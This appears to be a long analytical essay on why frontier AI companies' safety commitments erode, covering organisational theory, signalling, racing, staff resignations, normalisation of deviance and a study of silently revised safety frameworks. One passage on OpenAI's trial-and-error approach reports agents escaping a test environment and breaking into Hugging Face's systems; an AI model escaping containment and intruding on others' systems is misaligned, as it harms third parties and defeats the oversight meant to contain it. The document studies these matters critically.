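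The rules an organisation is expected to adopt sometimes get in the way of its work. It can then refuse to adopt them and lose support, or admit that they do not fit and lose credibility. Meyer and Rowan thought many organisations avoid this choice through decoupling, which means keeping the rules formally in place without letting them govern the work. Managers leave the difficult parts to professionals, set vague goals, collect little data on results and turn inspection into a ritual. In their example, hospitals try to ignore information about cure rates.

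This can happen without anyone lying. People assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and they often work hard to make things turn out well. Meyer and Rowan call this good faith "in no way fraudulent". Outsiders such as accreditors and boards of trustees also take part, because they find it easier to accept a credential than to check what it certifies.

Decoupling is most likely where outsiders cannot judge the output. Customers of a frontier AI company can find out in an afternoon whether its model writes working code, but they cannot find out whether the company has made a catastrophe less likely. Competition should therefore put much more pressure on the quality of the product than on the quality of the safety work.

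Meyer and Rowan also expected organisations in the same industry to have similar formal structures but quite different practices. The frontier frameworks do look alike, and METR repeatedly found the same nine parts in them, but companies copying a sensible idea would produce similar documents too. Meyer and Rowan further predicted that such organisations would try to minimise inspection, which fits Anthropic badly because it invited METR's critical reviews.

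### Organised hypocrisy

A company's investors want growth, while some employees and governments want caution. In *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, Brunsson (1986) argued that an organisation facing incompatible demands can satisfy some people with talk, others with decisions and others with what it produces.

He took his main examples from Swedish local government. One city had money for only one large investment. Before an election, its leading politicians put a new school at the top of a list of 44 projects and campaigned on it. A few weeks after the election, the same politicians ranked the school next to last. The next month's budget included four other projects but not the school. In less than a year, the city had backed many projects but paid to build only one, a new town hall.

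Brunsson (1989) argues in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* that a conflict between what an organisation says and what it does can help it survive. "Hypocrisy" here describes the organisation and does not accuse its members. If one department handles public statements, another takes decisions and a third builds products, each can be consistent. In an AI company, policy staff might write the safety framework and brief governments while product teams ship models on the schedule investors expect, and all of them might be sincere.

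Meyer and Rowan thought a displayed rule might have little effect on the work. Brunsson made the stronger claim that talk in one direction could make it easier to act in the other, because it satisfies people who would otherwise object. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2020), in *Timely Hypocrisy*, describe his example of a council for gender equality, which reassures everyone that someone is dealing with the problem and so lets the organisation put off doing anything about it. If safety frameworks work like this, a company with an eloquent one could race faster than a company with none, since its worried employees would stay and its regulators would relax. This is hard to test because nobody can observe the same company without its framework.

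### Cheap talk and costly signals

Outsiders who know this may wonder whether they can learn anything from a company's promise. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same thing, as when a driver indicates before turning. It is weak evidence when an insincere speaker would gain from being believed. A costly signal is more convincing because an insincere speaker would lose too much by copying it.

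Even an expensive pledge is believable only if keeping it would cost an insincere company more than a sincere one. In an invented example, two companies are considering a pledge to delay any model whose safeguards are not ready. If outsiders believe the pledge, it is worth $100 million to either company in easier hiring and customers' trust. The sincere company has been building safeguards, so it would need only a short delay, costing $60 million. The insincere company has built very little, and keeping the pledge would cost it $140 million. If a regulator makes companies keep their word, the sincere company would gain $40 million by pledging and the insincere one would lose $40 million, so only the sincere company makes the pledge and outsiders can believe it.

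Small changes to the example ruin this result.

| Invented case | Sincere company's gain from pledging | Insincere company's gain from pledging | Who pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must keep the pledge, at a cost of $60m and $140m | $40m | −$40m | Sincere company only |
| Both must keep the pledge, at a cost of $60m each | $40m | $40m | Both |
| Breaking the pledge costs only $10m, and the insincere company breaks it | $40m | $90m | Both |
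| Both must keep the pledge, at a cost of $60m and $140m, but there is only a one-in-four chance that it ever applies | $85m on average | $65m on average | Both |

When both companies pledge, outsiders can't use the pledge to tell which one is sincere, and once they realise this they should stop rewarding it. If the penalty for breaking the pledge is weak, the insincere company profits more than the sincere one. Deterring the insincere company from pledging would take a penalty larger than the $100 million it gains.

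The one-in-four case is the closest to a real pause commitment, which applies only in a situation that may be years away or never arise. Even if perfectly enforced, such a promise might not be a convincing signal on the day the company makes it. Outsiders learn more from a commitment that has immediate drawbacks for the company and would have greater ones for a careless company. Opening internal records to a critical reviewer is a fair example, since a company with serious problems has more to lose.

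The companies in the first case differ in what it would cost them to keep the pledge, so "insincere" is too harsh a word for the example. Leaders who sincerely intend to keep the pledge but have not paid for the safeguards would face the same $140 million bill.

### What staff told interviewers

Researchers have looked for decoupling by interviewing people who do safety and ethics work in technology companies. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former members of responsible-AI teams, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. The companies had from about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees.

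The ethics workers mostly found their colleagues friendly and keen to help, but the workers lacked authority and resources. Power in these companies centred on product launches, so a concern that might delay a launch could easily go unaddressed. Managers rewarded measurable results, and prevented harms are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on to persuade colleagues. With little formal backing, people who raised problems took a considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

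Ali and colleagues distinguish a policy that has little to do with daily practice from one that staff carry out faithfully but that does little to achieve its goal. Anthropic spent substantial resources putting its ASL-3 protections into practice, so they don't fit the first description. It is much harder to say whether they have made a biological attack less likely.

The sample may be skewed. The team contacted more than 150 people, and many refused, some because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or the people with the worst stories may have been unable to talk.

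A study of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, is closer to the work that frontier frameworks require. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with testers. Ten worked for technology companies, and most of the others were university researchers. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. Serious problems found at that stage required expensive rework.

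One tester recalled his boss hinting that the testers should let the defenders win to save trouble later. Another broke into a weather prediction system and paused its sensors. The defenders could not fix the flaw, and furious managers ordered the testers to stop. An engineer at an e-commerce platform said her company aimed to be "the second least" compliant in AI safety, which would keep regulators away without spoiling the product for customers.

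Some accounts were less bleak. A team testing a psychological therapy system arranged for human counsellors to help users who showed signs of distress. A tester of a virtual try-on app said that early results fell short of the standard for release on Apple's App Store, which put the team under a lot of pressure. An outside gatekeeper that can block a release, as Apple could here, can make a test result hard to ignore.

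Small interview studies cannot show how common any of this is. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), the broadest survey of the evidence, reviews 161 studies of practitioners published from 2019 to August 2025. It found that practitioners had become more aware of the issues, the work had become more professional and routine, and companies were using more toolkits and guidelines. However, training remained limited and support from employers was uneven. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, so they know the industry well but also have a stake in its reputation.

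Other summaries of the research put more weight on the obstacles. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) points to weak, unaccountable decision-making and haphazard priorities, and *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) points to pushback from leaders and the pace of profit-driven work. Together, the studies suggest that partial decoupling is common and complete decoupling is unlikely. But much of this research concerns fairness, privacy and similar problems in ordinary technology companies. A frontier company founded by people worried about catastrophe may give its safety staff more influence, but these studies don't show whether it does.

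### How a promise can change the company that makes it

The best reply accepts that companies often fall short of what they say. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argued in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* that gaps between words and deeds on corporate social responsibility (CSR) can lead to improvement. Aspirational talk, meaning statements of ideals that a company does not yet live up to, gives employees, campaigners and regulators a standard to hold the company to.

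Christensen and colleagues argue that Brunsson looks at too short a period. Talk that replaces action at first may still lead to it later. They cite a study of the oil company Shell, whose lofty statements about sustainable development drew it into discussions with its critics and eventually led it to revise some of its practices. Lisa Koep found something similar when she interviewed corporate social responsibility (CSR) professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States. One executive described public statements as a "commitment device", according to Emerald Publishing's *Companies need to be ambitious with their CSR strategies. This is why*.

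Like the theory it answers, this argument doesn't depend on whether the company is sincere. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2021), in *Talk-action Dynamics*, set aside the speaker's state of mind because it is hard to establish and irrelevant to whether the words succeed. The outcome depends on how other people respond to the words. If employees and critics treat a statement as a promise and keep demanding results, it can start to bind a company that made it mainly for show.

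They do not think this always works. Hershey, Mars, Nestlé and Toms all said they supported ending child slavery, while child labour remained the basis of cheap cocoa production in West Africa. A company can also profess an ideal indefinitely by saying that it is still working on it, though employees may lose patience. *When Aspirational Talk Backfires*, a study of a cosmetics company with an award-winning sustainability record, found that high aspirations raised employees' moral expectations, so failing to meet them could look like hypocrisy. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) argues that staff eventually disengage when managers cling to rhetoric meant to persuade themselves.

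Anthropic's experience supports both sides. Its public reporting on safeguards helped staff argue against loosening the jailbreak filters, which is how aspirational talk should work. Critics also often quoted the pause commitment for more than two years, but Anthropic withdrew it anyway. A company that can rewrite its promises can remove the words its critics rely on. These cases suggest that public promises can hold a company to moderately expensive safeguards more easily than to a long halt in its main business.

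### What the view predicts

If commitments mainly win support, companies should publicise new ones more than removals. New commitments attract applicants and praise, but removing one attracts criticism, so companies have an incentive to mention removals briefly or not at all. Comparing successive frameworks with the companies' own summaries of the changes can test this prediction. Anthropic openly announced that it was dropping the pause commitment, which counts against the prediction, but it removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its framework without explanation, which counts in favour.

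If this view is right, we would expect safety units to have impressive titles and publications but little power to stop a launch. Much of the reputational benefit comes from having the unit at all, whereas giving it a veto could block a release. OpenAI's Superalignment team fits this pattern if Fortune's sources were right that it never received the computing power it was promised. A safety team that regularly delayed products over the objections of senior managers would be strong evidence against the view.

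If this view is right, companies should also drop promises that are about to become burdensome. Anthropic's pause commitment fits this prediction, but its ASL-3 commitment does not, since Anthropic kept it when it became binding. Anthropic may have made the sacrifices involved to win trust, but if every sacrifice is explained that way, no evidence could count against the view. A fairer test is whether companies also make sacrifices that outsiders are unlikely to notice or reward.

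Even a clear pattern of dropped promises would not prove that the promises were for show, because a sincere company might also drop them under enough pressure. The company's earlier behavior should help tell the two cases apart. If a commitment served mainly to win support, it should have had little effect on the company's work even when it was easy to keep.

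## The view that sincere commitments give way to competition and growth

The third explanation is that the people who made the early promises meant them. On this view, the promises affected the company's work while they were easy to keep, then weakened as rivals caught up and the company had more to lose from delays. This could happen without anyone lying or no longer caring about safety.

Sincere safety commitments could weaken in two ways. People might reason their way into relaxing them, because a company that thinks its rivals are less careful will start to count staying ahead of them as a safety measure. Or the company might drift away from its rules, as small departures cause no harm and come to seem normal. If all the companies agreed to slow down, they would have much less reason to treat speed as a safety measure, but even a company with no rivals could still drift.

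### Why a careful company might think it has to lead

The argument starts from Dario Amodei's claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk from AI depends on the people who build it and the societies that govern it. When he was deciding whether to work on AI, he writes, he disagreed with people who imagined that building it was like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Developers choose how carefully to train a model, how hard to test it and whether to hold it back when something looks wrong.

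The rest of the argument is that powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company takes part, that a catastrophe is less likely if the leading developer is careful, and that this company is more careful than its rivals. The conclusion is that the world is safer with this company in front, and that anything that lets a rival overtake it is dangerous.

Anyone who accepts this reasoning has to weigh the benefits of a safety measure against the risks of delay. Three more months of testing might make one model safer, but they also raise the chance that a less careful company builds the next one. Staff who want to skip the delay can therefore argue for doing so on safety grounds, without mentioning money.

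The argument has several weak points. Staff at three companies can each believe that theirs is the most careful, and then all three speed up. A company that pushes ahead also gives its rivals a reason to hurry. And a lead improves safety only if the company eventually uses it to slow down. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control and then pause, using its lead to research how to control stronger systems. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, Anthropic would have sped up the race for years to gain a few weeks for that research.

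### Coxon's resignation and the replies from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on training AI models, resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In a post on X, reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), he said neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, he said, understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly.

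According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide by themselves whether to develop such powerful systems.

Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team called Cognitive Oversight, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said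 companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, even though researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

These statements are good evidence that the fear is real. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and two of its research leaders had just told prospective buyers that nobody there knew how to make the company's eventual product safe. It is harder to see how that admission would work as advertising, though talk of dangerously powerful AI can. Hubinger's number is not unusual either. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, and at 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI.

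Coxon also gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, two months before any would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He kept a stake in the industry through his OpenAI shares, but waiting until November would have been easy and probably very lucrative.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about the future, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also noticed perhaps "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which made racing easier to justify.

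People outside the companies had described the same race well before this. After the safety researcher Steven Adler announced that he had left OpenAI, Fortune (2025) quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called the contest to build AGI "a race towards the edge of a cliff". Russell pointed out that even the chief executives taking part had said the winner might well cause human extinction. The Next Web called the race a trap rather than hypocrisy, since everyone involved seemed to believe in the danger and to think they couldn't stop alone. Cal Newport was less sympathetic, and responded to Hubinger's post with an essay called *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

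### Zarkesh's account of how the reasoning changed Anthropic

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead an internal research infrastructure team and left around August 2026. Zarkesh saw the company's reasoning change over that time. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, still believes that Anthropic's founders were sincere, that the company selects for altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world.

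Zarkesh thinks the trouble began with that sincerity. If Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, there is an altruistic case for keeping it ahead, and compromises on safety become easier to defend. Zarkesh gradually became disturbed by how hard it seemed to justify any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind.

The letter traces this through Anthropic's strategy. At first the company was unsure whether to do any research that made models more capable. Then it aimed to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward. Eventually people there came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, as desirable. Each change was modest, but the last position is close to the opposite of the first.

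Zarkesh gives two examples of safety policies that gave way to competition. One is the pause commitment, whose removal Kaplan openly defended by pointing to competitors. The other is Anthropic's decision to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which it does not keep business customers' data. Anthropic later reversed that decision. Keeping the data can help a company investigate misuse, but many businesses would rather it did not.

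Both examples were already public, and the letter describes no internal meeting at which someone raised a safety concern and lost to a competitive argument. Its account of how the company came to view its rivals is more original. Anthropic justifies its speed largely by saying that it does not trust anyone else to lead. If it began to think better of OpenAI, its case for moving fast would weaken. Zarkesh thinks this gives the company an incentive to stay pessimistic about its competitors, and that individual employees feel it too. Someone who took the job to do good will find it very uncomfortable to consider that the job may be doing harm.

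Zarkesh did not fully recognise this bias until after leaving. Coxon's remark about paranoia also suggests it, but the two accounts are not wholly independent, because Zarkesh wrote more than two months after a resignation that the whole industry had discussed. Anthropic might still be right that its rivals are careless, even if it has an interest in thinking so.

In the letter, Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with some recent sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run, but doubts that the company has been good for the world overall. In Zarkesh's view, Anthropic advanced the frontier itself, put pressure on OpenAI and Google, and helped Chinese developers, who could train their own models on its models' answers, a technique called distillation. If that is right, Anthropic has sped up the race it feared.

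### Normalisation of deviance

A company's drift away from its safety commitments can be explained without a theory about its rivals. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) retell her account in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* and apply it to frontier AI companies.

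The shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals called O-rings. In the years before the disaster, engineers saw that hot gas was eroding the seals and openly documented the damage. But each safe return seemed to confirm that the damage was tolerable. NASA was also under pressure because it had already postponed launches several times. Engineers originally had to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 anyone who wanted to stop one had to show that it was unsafe.

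The night before Challenger's launch, engineers from Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against flying because temperatures were forecast to be below freezing and the cold might make the seals fail. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off.

Vaughan thought the managers, who were competent and experienced, sincerely believed the launch was safe and had not knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. Their organisation had spent years giving them reasons to think it was safe.

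The space shuttle's past successes were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Challenger's last flight was the programme's 25th. If every launch had carried a 4% chance of disaster, 24 successes in a row would still have happened about 38% of the time. A run of successes is even weaker evidence of safety for AI, because each new model can do things that earlier ones could not.

Barkett and colleagues list four mechanisms that recur in such disasters. One is structural secrecy, in which information doesn't reach the people who need it because the work is spread across many teams, even though no one is hiding anything.

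| Mechanism | Example from an earlier disaster | Counterpart in AI, according to Barkett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA had already fallen behind its launch schedule | Companies race one another, and the United States races China |
| False assurance from past success | Safe flights made damaged seals seem acceptable | A model that causes no catastrophe lowers the standard for the next |
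| Structural secrecy | Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant handled odd readings informally and did not report them systematically | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases |
| Weakening of independent oversight | Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX airliner | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks |

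They conclude that a company can complete every safety process and still drift towards a disaster, because staff can keep following the rules while their idea of an acceptable result changes.

Anthropic's record fits this pattern of drift only in part. After finishing one round of tests late, Anthropic decided to test less often. That could be drift, with the company changing the rule to fit the lapse, or it could be a correction, as Anthropic said. But Anthropic disclosed the lapse, whereas in the usual pattern nobody remarks on small lapses. When it activated its ASL-3 protections, it also put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe, which NASA had stopped doing. The removal of the pause commitment is a poor example of drift, because Anthropic's leaders debated it for a year and announced it.

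The comparison with past disasters has a further weakness, which Barkett and colleagues partly acknowledge. They chose three organisations that had disasters, so their cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in every industry examined, from oil and gas to healthcare. If so, many organisations must drift without a catastrophe, and signs of drift at an AI company would be weak evidence of how close it is to one. They would still be a good reason to distrust the company's own sense of what is normal.

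### Robinson on trial and error at OpenAI

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He explained his resignation in The Atlantic in October 2026.

OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and strengthens the safeguards in response, a method it calls iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's objection that this approach, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He added that the failures were getting bigger as the systems became more capable.

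Risk accumulates over repeated launches, which would explain why he said "guarantees". If each launch independently had a 10% chance of a serious failure, a company making 12 launches would have about a 72% chance of at least one such failure. That may be acceptable when the failure is a chatbot giving a stupid answer, since the company can apologise and fix it. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Robinson cited that breach as a sign that OpenAI was the wrong place to develop systems that might become smarter than people.

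This argument challenges the view of safety commitments as working rules, because learning from mistakes stops being sensible once a single mistake could be irrecoverable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aircraft or reactor safety.

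Because trial and error is OpenAI's declared method, it doesn't depart from the company's rules and so isn't strictly normalisation of deviance in Vaughan's sense. Robinson's description of daily life at the company is closer to what she meant. In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), he says that his former colleagues "try to make good choices" but that the company sprints from one launch to the next. He and his colleagues were so busy that they seldom had a chance to consider big changes, and OpenAI could carry on as before without anyone having to reject them.

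OpenAI replied that it does pause training and hold models back when it needs to slow down, and that it was improving its security, its monitoring and its work with outside evaluators. That same week it shelved a launch after the model failed safety tests, so its procedures could still stop a launch. The comparison with nuclear power and aviation also makes those industries look better than they were, since they learned many of their rules from accidents. AI companies can copy those industries' habits without repeating the accidents, but they will have to work out for themselves what a backup system for a misbehaving model looks like.

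### How growth raises the price of a delay

A promise can become harder to keep even if nobody changes their mind about it. Anthropic reported revenue of $1.16 billion for the first half of 2025, or about $0.58 billion a quarter. For the third quarter of 2026, it reported $16.8 billion, with more than 80% coming from model versions released in the previous six months.

Suppose that safety work had delayed each of those new models by three months. The delay would have put up to about $13.4 billion of revenue at risk, which is 80% of the third-quarter figure. If new models accounted for the same share of revenue in early 2025, a similar delay then would have put about $0.46 billion at risk. Anthropic's actual share in 2025 may have been different, but even if all its revenue in early 2025 had come from new models, the amount at risk would have grown 23-fold in little more than a year.

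| Cost of a three-month delay | Average quarter, first half of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $0.58 billion | $16.8 billion |
| Revenue exposed, at 80% | $0.46 billion | $13.4 billion |
| Loss if a tenth of exposed revenue disappears | $0.05 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Loss if a quarter of exposed revenue disappears | $0.12 billion | $3.4 billion |

Not all exposed revenue would be lost, because most customers would probably keep paying for the older model until the new one arrived, and some purchases would come three months late. Even after a three-month delay, a model that came out five months ago would also have been on sale for part of the period. The lasting loss comes from customers who move to a rival and stay there, or who give up on a project that needed the better model. How many would do so depends heavily on what rivals are selling, and customers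 would have few better alternatives if every company delayed at once.

Growth also gives the company more money for safety. In this example, a three-month delay puts the same share of Anthropic's revenue at risk as it did in 2025, and a company earning $16.8 billion a quarter can hire far more people to get the safeguards ready on time. So the larger dollar figure alone doesn't prove that Anthropic can no longer afford to keep its promises. The pressure comes from investors' expectations and spending commitments, which have also grown. Investors who bought shares in the November listing expect revenue to keep rising quickly, and a company that has ordered computing power for that growth must pay for it even if a model is late.

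Some insiders had complained about this kind of pressure before. Tech Brew (2026) reported two resignations in February. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI had pledged to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers, but Hitzig predicted that these pledges would erode because the company was building an "economic engine" that would give it a reason to break them. Even Amodei has described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap", according to Quartz.

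The companies helped build this trap, though. Anthropic couldn't control what OpenAI did, but it chose to sell Claude, take large investments and list its shares. Its leaders would say they needed the money to stay at the frontier, which they thought they had to do for safety. The belief that a careful company must lead thus becomes a reason to grow, and growth makes each delay more expensive. People can be sincere throughout this process and still be partly responsible for the outcome.

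### What leading might buy

Defenders of Anthropic's approach think the lead has been worth having. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the aim as a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build carefully and still succeed, so that others have to compete on safety. He argues that declining to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments.

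Some evidence supports this. Other companies followed Anthropic in publishing safety frameworks, and several laws now draw on the idea. Even CA23, a severe critic, accepts that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Zarkesh credits the company with valuable alignment research and with raising awareness of AI's risks. Researchers also need access to the most capable models to study the dangers that only those models pose.

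But most of these benefits only require a company to be near the front, not first. Anthropic published its framework in 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead of it commercially. A company that slipped a few months behind might lose some customers and some influence with governments, but it is unlikely to lose all of either. The case for leading would be stronger with an estimate of how much influence each month of lead adds, but nobody seems to have tried to make one.

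The judgement also depends on how hard the safety problem is. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), thinks a company can be the best available and still be inadequate. If careful engineering and good intentions are enough to make advanced AI safe, it matters a great deal that the most careful company wins. But if the problem is much harder than that, as Mowshowitz suspects it might be, having the best company win offers little protection.

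### Calls for joint limits

In that September essay, Amodei wrote that the industry had to slow down how fast it was making models more capable, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In a letter that July, AI company employees had asked for tools to do this. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's call. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also backed it.

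Amodei's November essay set out principles for legislation. The principles listed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Amodei opposed a general pause, but he proposed limiting how fast AI can build better AI, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help develop the next one.

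If joint limits made every leading company wait 90 days, about as long as the delay in the worked example, none would lose many customers to a faster rival. A company also could not argue that its own caution would hand the lead to someone worse. Joint limits fit the third explanation, since leaders who feel trapped in a race should want a rule that binds everyone.

A company could also ask for limits for other reasons. Karpf objects that the company asking for them was ahead of its competitors at the time, with two profitable quarters behind it and a share sale coming up. A rule that slows every company down can benefit the leading one. He also asks why the AI industry should regulate itself at all. So far the chief executives have mostly offered statements, which are easy to make. Support for a particular law that would leave their own company worse off than its rivals would be much better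 evidence.

Whether a joint slowdown could work depends on what the companies want. If each would rather slow down together and keeps racing only because it fears that the others would not follow, trustworthy information about one another might be nearly enough. But if even one company would prefer to race while the rest slowed down, an agreement would need inspectors and penalties. Amodei and Altman speak as though their companies would slow down if others did. Karnofsky expects that some rivals would exploit a pause, which suggests that an agreement would need enforcement.

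Zarkesh thinks the companies have not built the trust that even the easier case requires. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) summarises the objection to the race to the top, which is that a company's good example may have little effect on rivals when they lack trust, communication and shared standards. For example, people at OpenAI can dismiss an excellent Anthropic safety report as a sales pitch, and people at Anthropic can suspect a trick when OpenAI offers a concession.

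The first test of this came in November 2026, when OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses, a measure of how badly each one predicts text. Lower losses generally mean a more capable model, so regulators or rivals could use them to track a company's progress. Zarkesh called the release "a true olive branch", because frontier companies guard these numbers closely and OpenAI had no assurance that others would do the same. The letter also concedes that a limit based on such losses might favour OpenAI, and that they are only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do, since later training and safety filters also affect this.

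Every other proposed measure also has flaws. Shared tests of capability and alignment are difficult to agree on and get harder to design as models improve. Outside evaluators will still face ambiguous cases in which each company has to trust that the others are following the spirit of the agreement. Zarkesh fears that Anthropic will find this especially hard, because distrust of its rivals has justified its speed. Anthropic will always have reasonable objections to any particular limit, and its staff may be unable to tell which objections they would still make if the limit favoured the company.

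## Whether written commitments weaken, and whether companies say so

Comparing successive versions of the companies' documents can help test the three explanations. If the commitments are working rules, later versions should make some stricter and others looser, and give reasons. If they are promises made mainly to win support, they should disappear from later versions without acknowledgement. If they are sincere promises weakened by competition, rival companies' promises should loosen at around the same time.

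*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), from the Oxford Internet Institute, is the most thorough test so far. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with any explanations the companies published for their changes, to find out how much a reader would learn about the changes from the explanations alone. Only seven of the developers had published more than one version. The study covers 710 commitments in twelve pairs of consecutive versions: four from xAI, two each from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one each from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean internet company Naver.

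### How the study counted changes

Zhu counted as a commitment any sentence in which a company binds itself to a practice, with wording from "must" down to "may". Zhu classed each commitment in the older version as unchanged, stronger, weaker, missing or relocated in the newer one. A relocated commitment now appears only in a companion document or a list of non-binding recommendations. Commitments that appeared only in the newer version counted as additions.

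If a company tightened a commitment in one respect and loosened it in another, the study counted it as weakened. Without these mixed cases, the share of weakened commitments falls from 75% to 70%.

A change was material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses or what happens as a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but renumbering a section is not.

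Zhu then counted a material change as announced if someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. A change was partly announced if the account named the commitment or its general type but not what had happened to it, and silent if the account did not mention even the type of commitment. Microsoft, for example, used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. Its changelog described this as "adjusting the update cadence", which counts as partly announced.

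The silent revision rate comes in two forms:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes when it replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. It announced 28, partly announced 31 and did not mention 27. The strict rate of unannounced changes is (27 + 31) ÷ 86, or 67%, and the lenient rate, which leaves out the partly announced changes, is 27 ÷ 86, or 31%.

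Stelling and colleagues cited this same revision, with good reason, as an example of a company explaining itself. In an account of more than 14,000 words, Anthropic openly defended dropping the pause commitment, but it listed very few individual changes. It did not mention that it had stopped promising to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its security audit commitments to a separate compliance document. It gave the new schedule for risk assessments but did not say that it had dropped an old trigger for testing, a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with training efficiency). Essays by individual employees do not count as the company's account.

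### How much weakened, and how much companies disclosed

Companies published some account of eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 64% were silent on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. The two readings differ on the 34% of changes for which the company named the subject but did not say what had changed.

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
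|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
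| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

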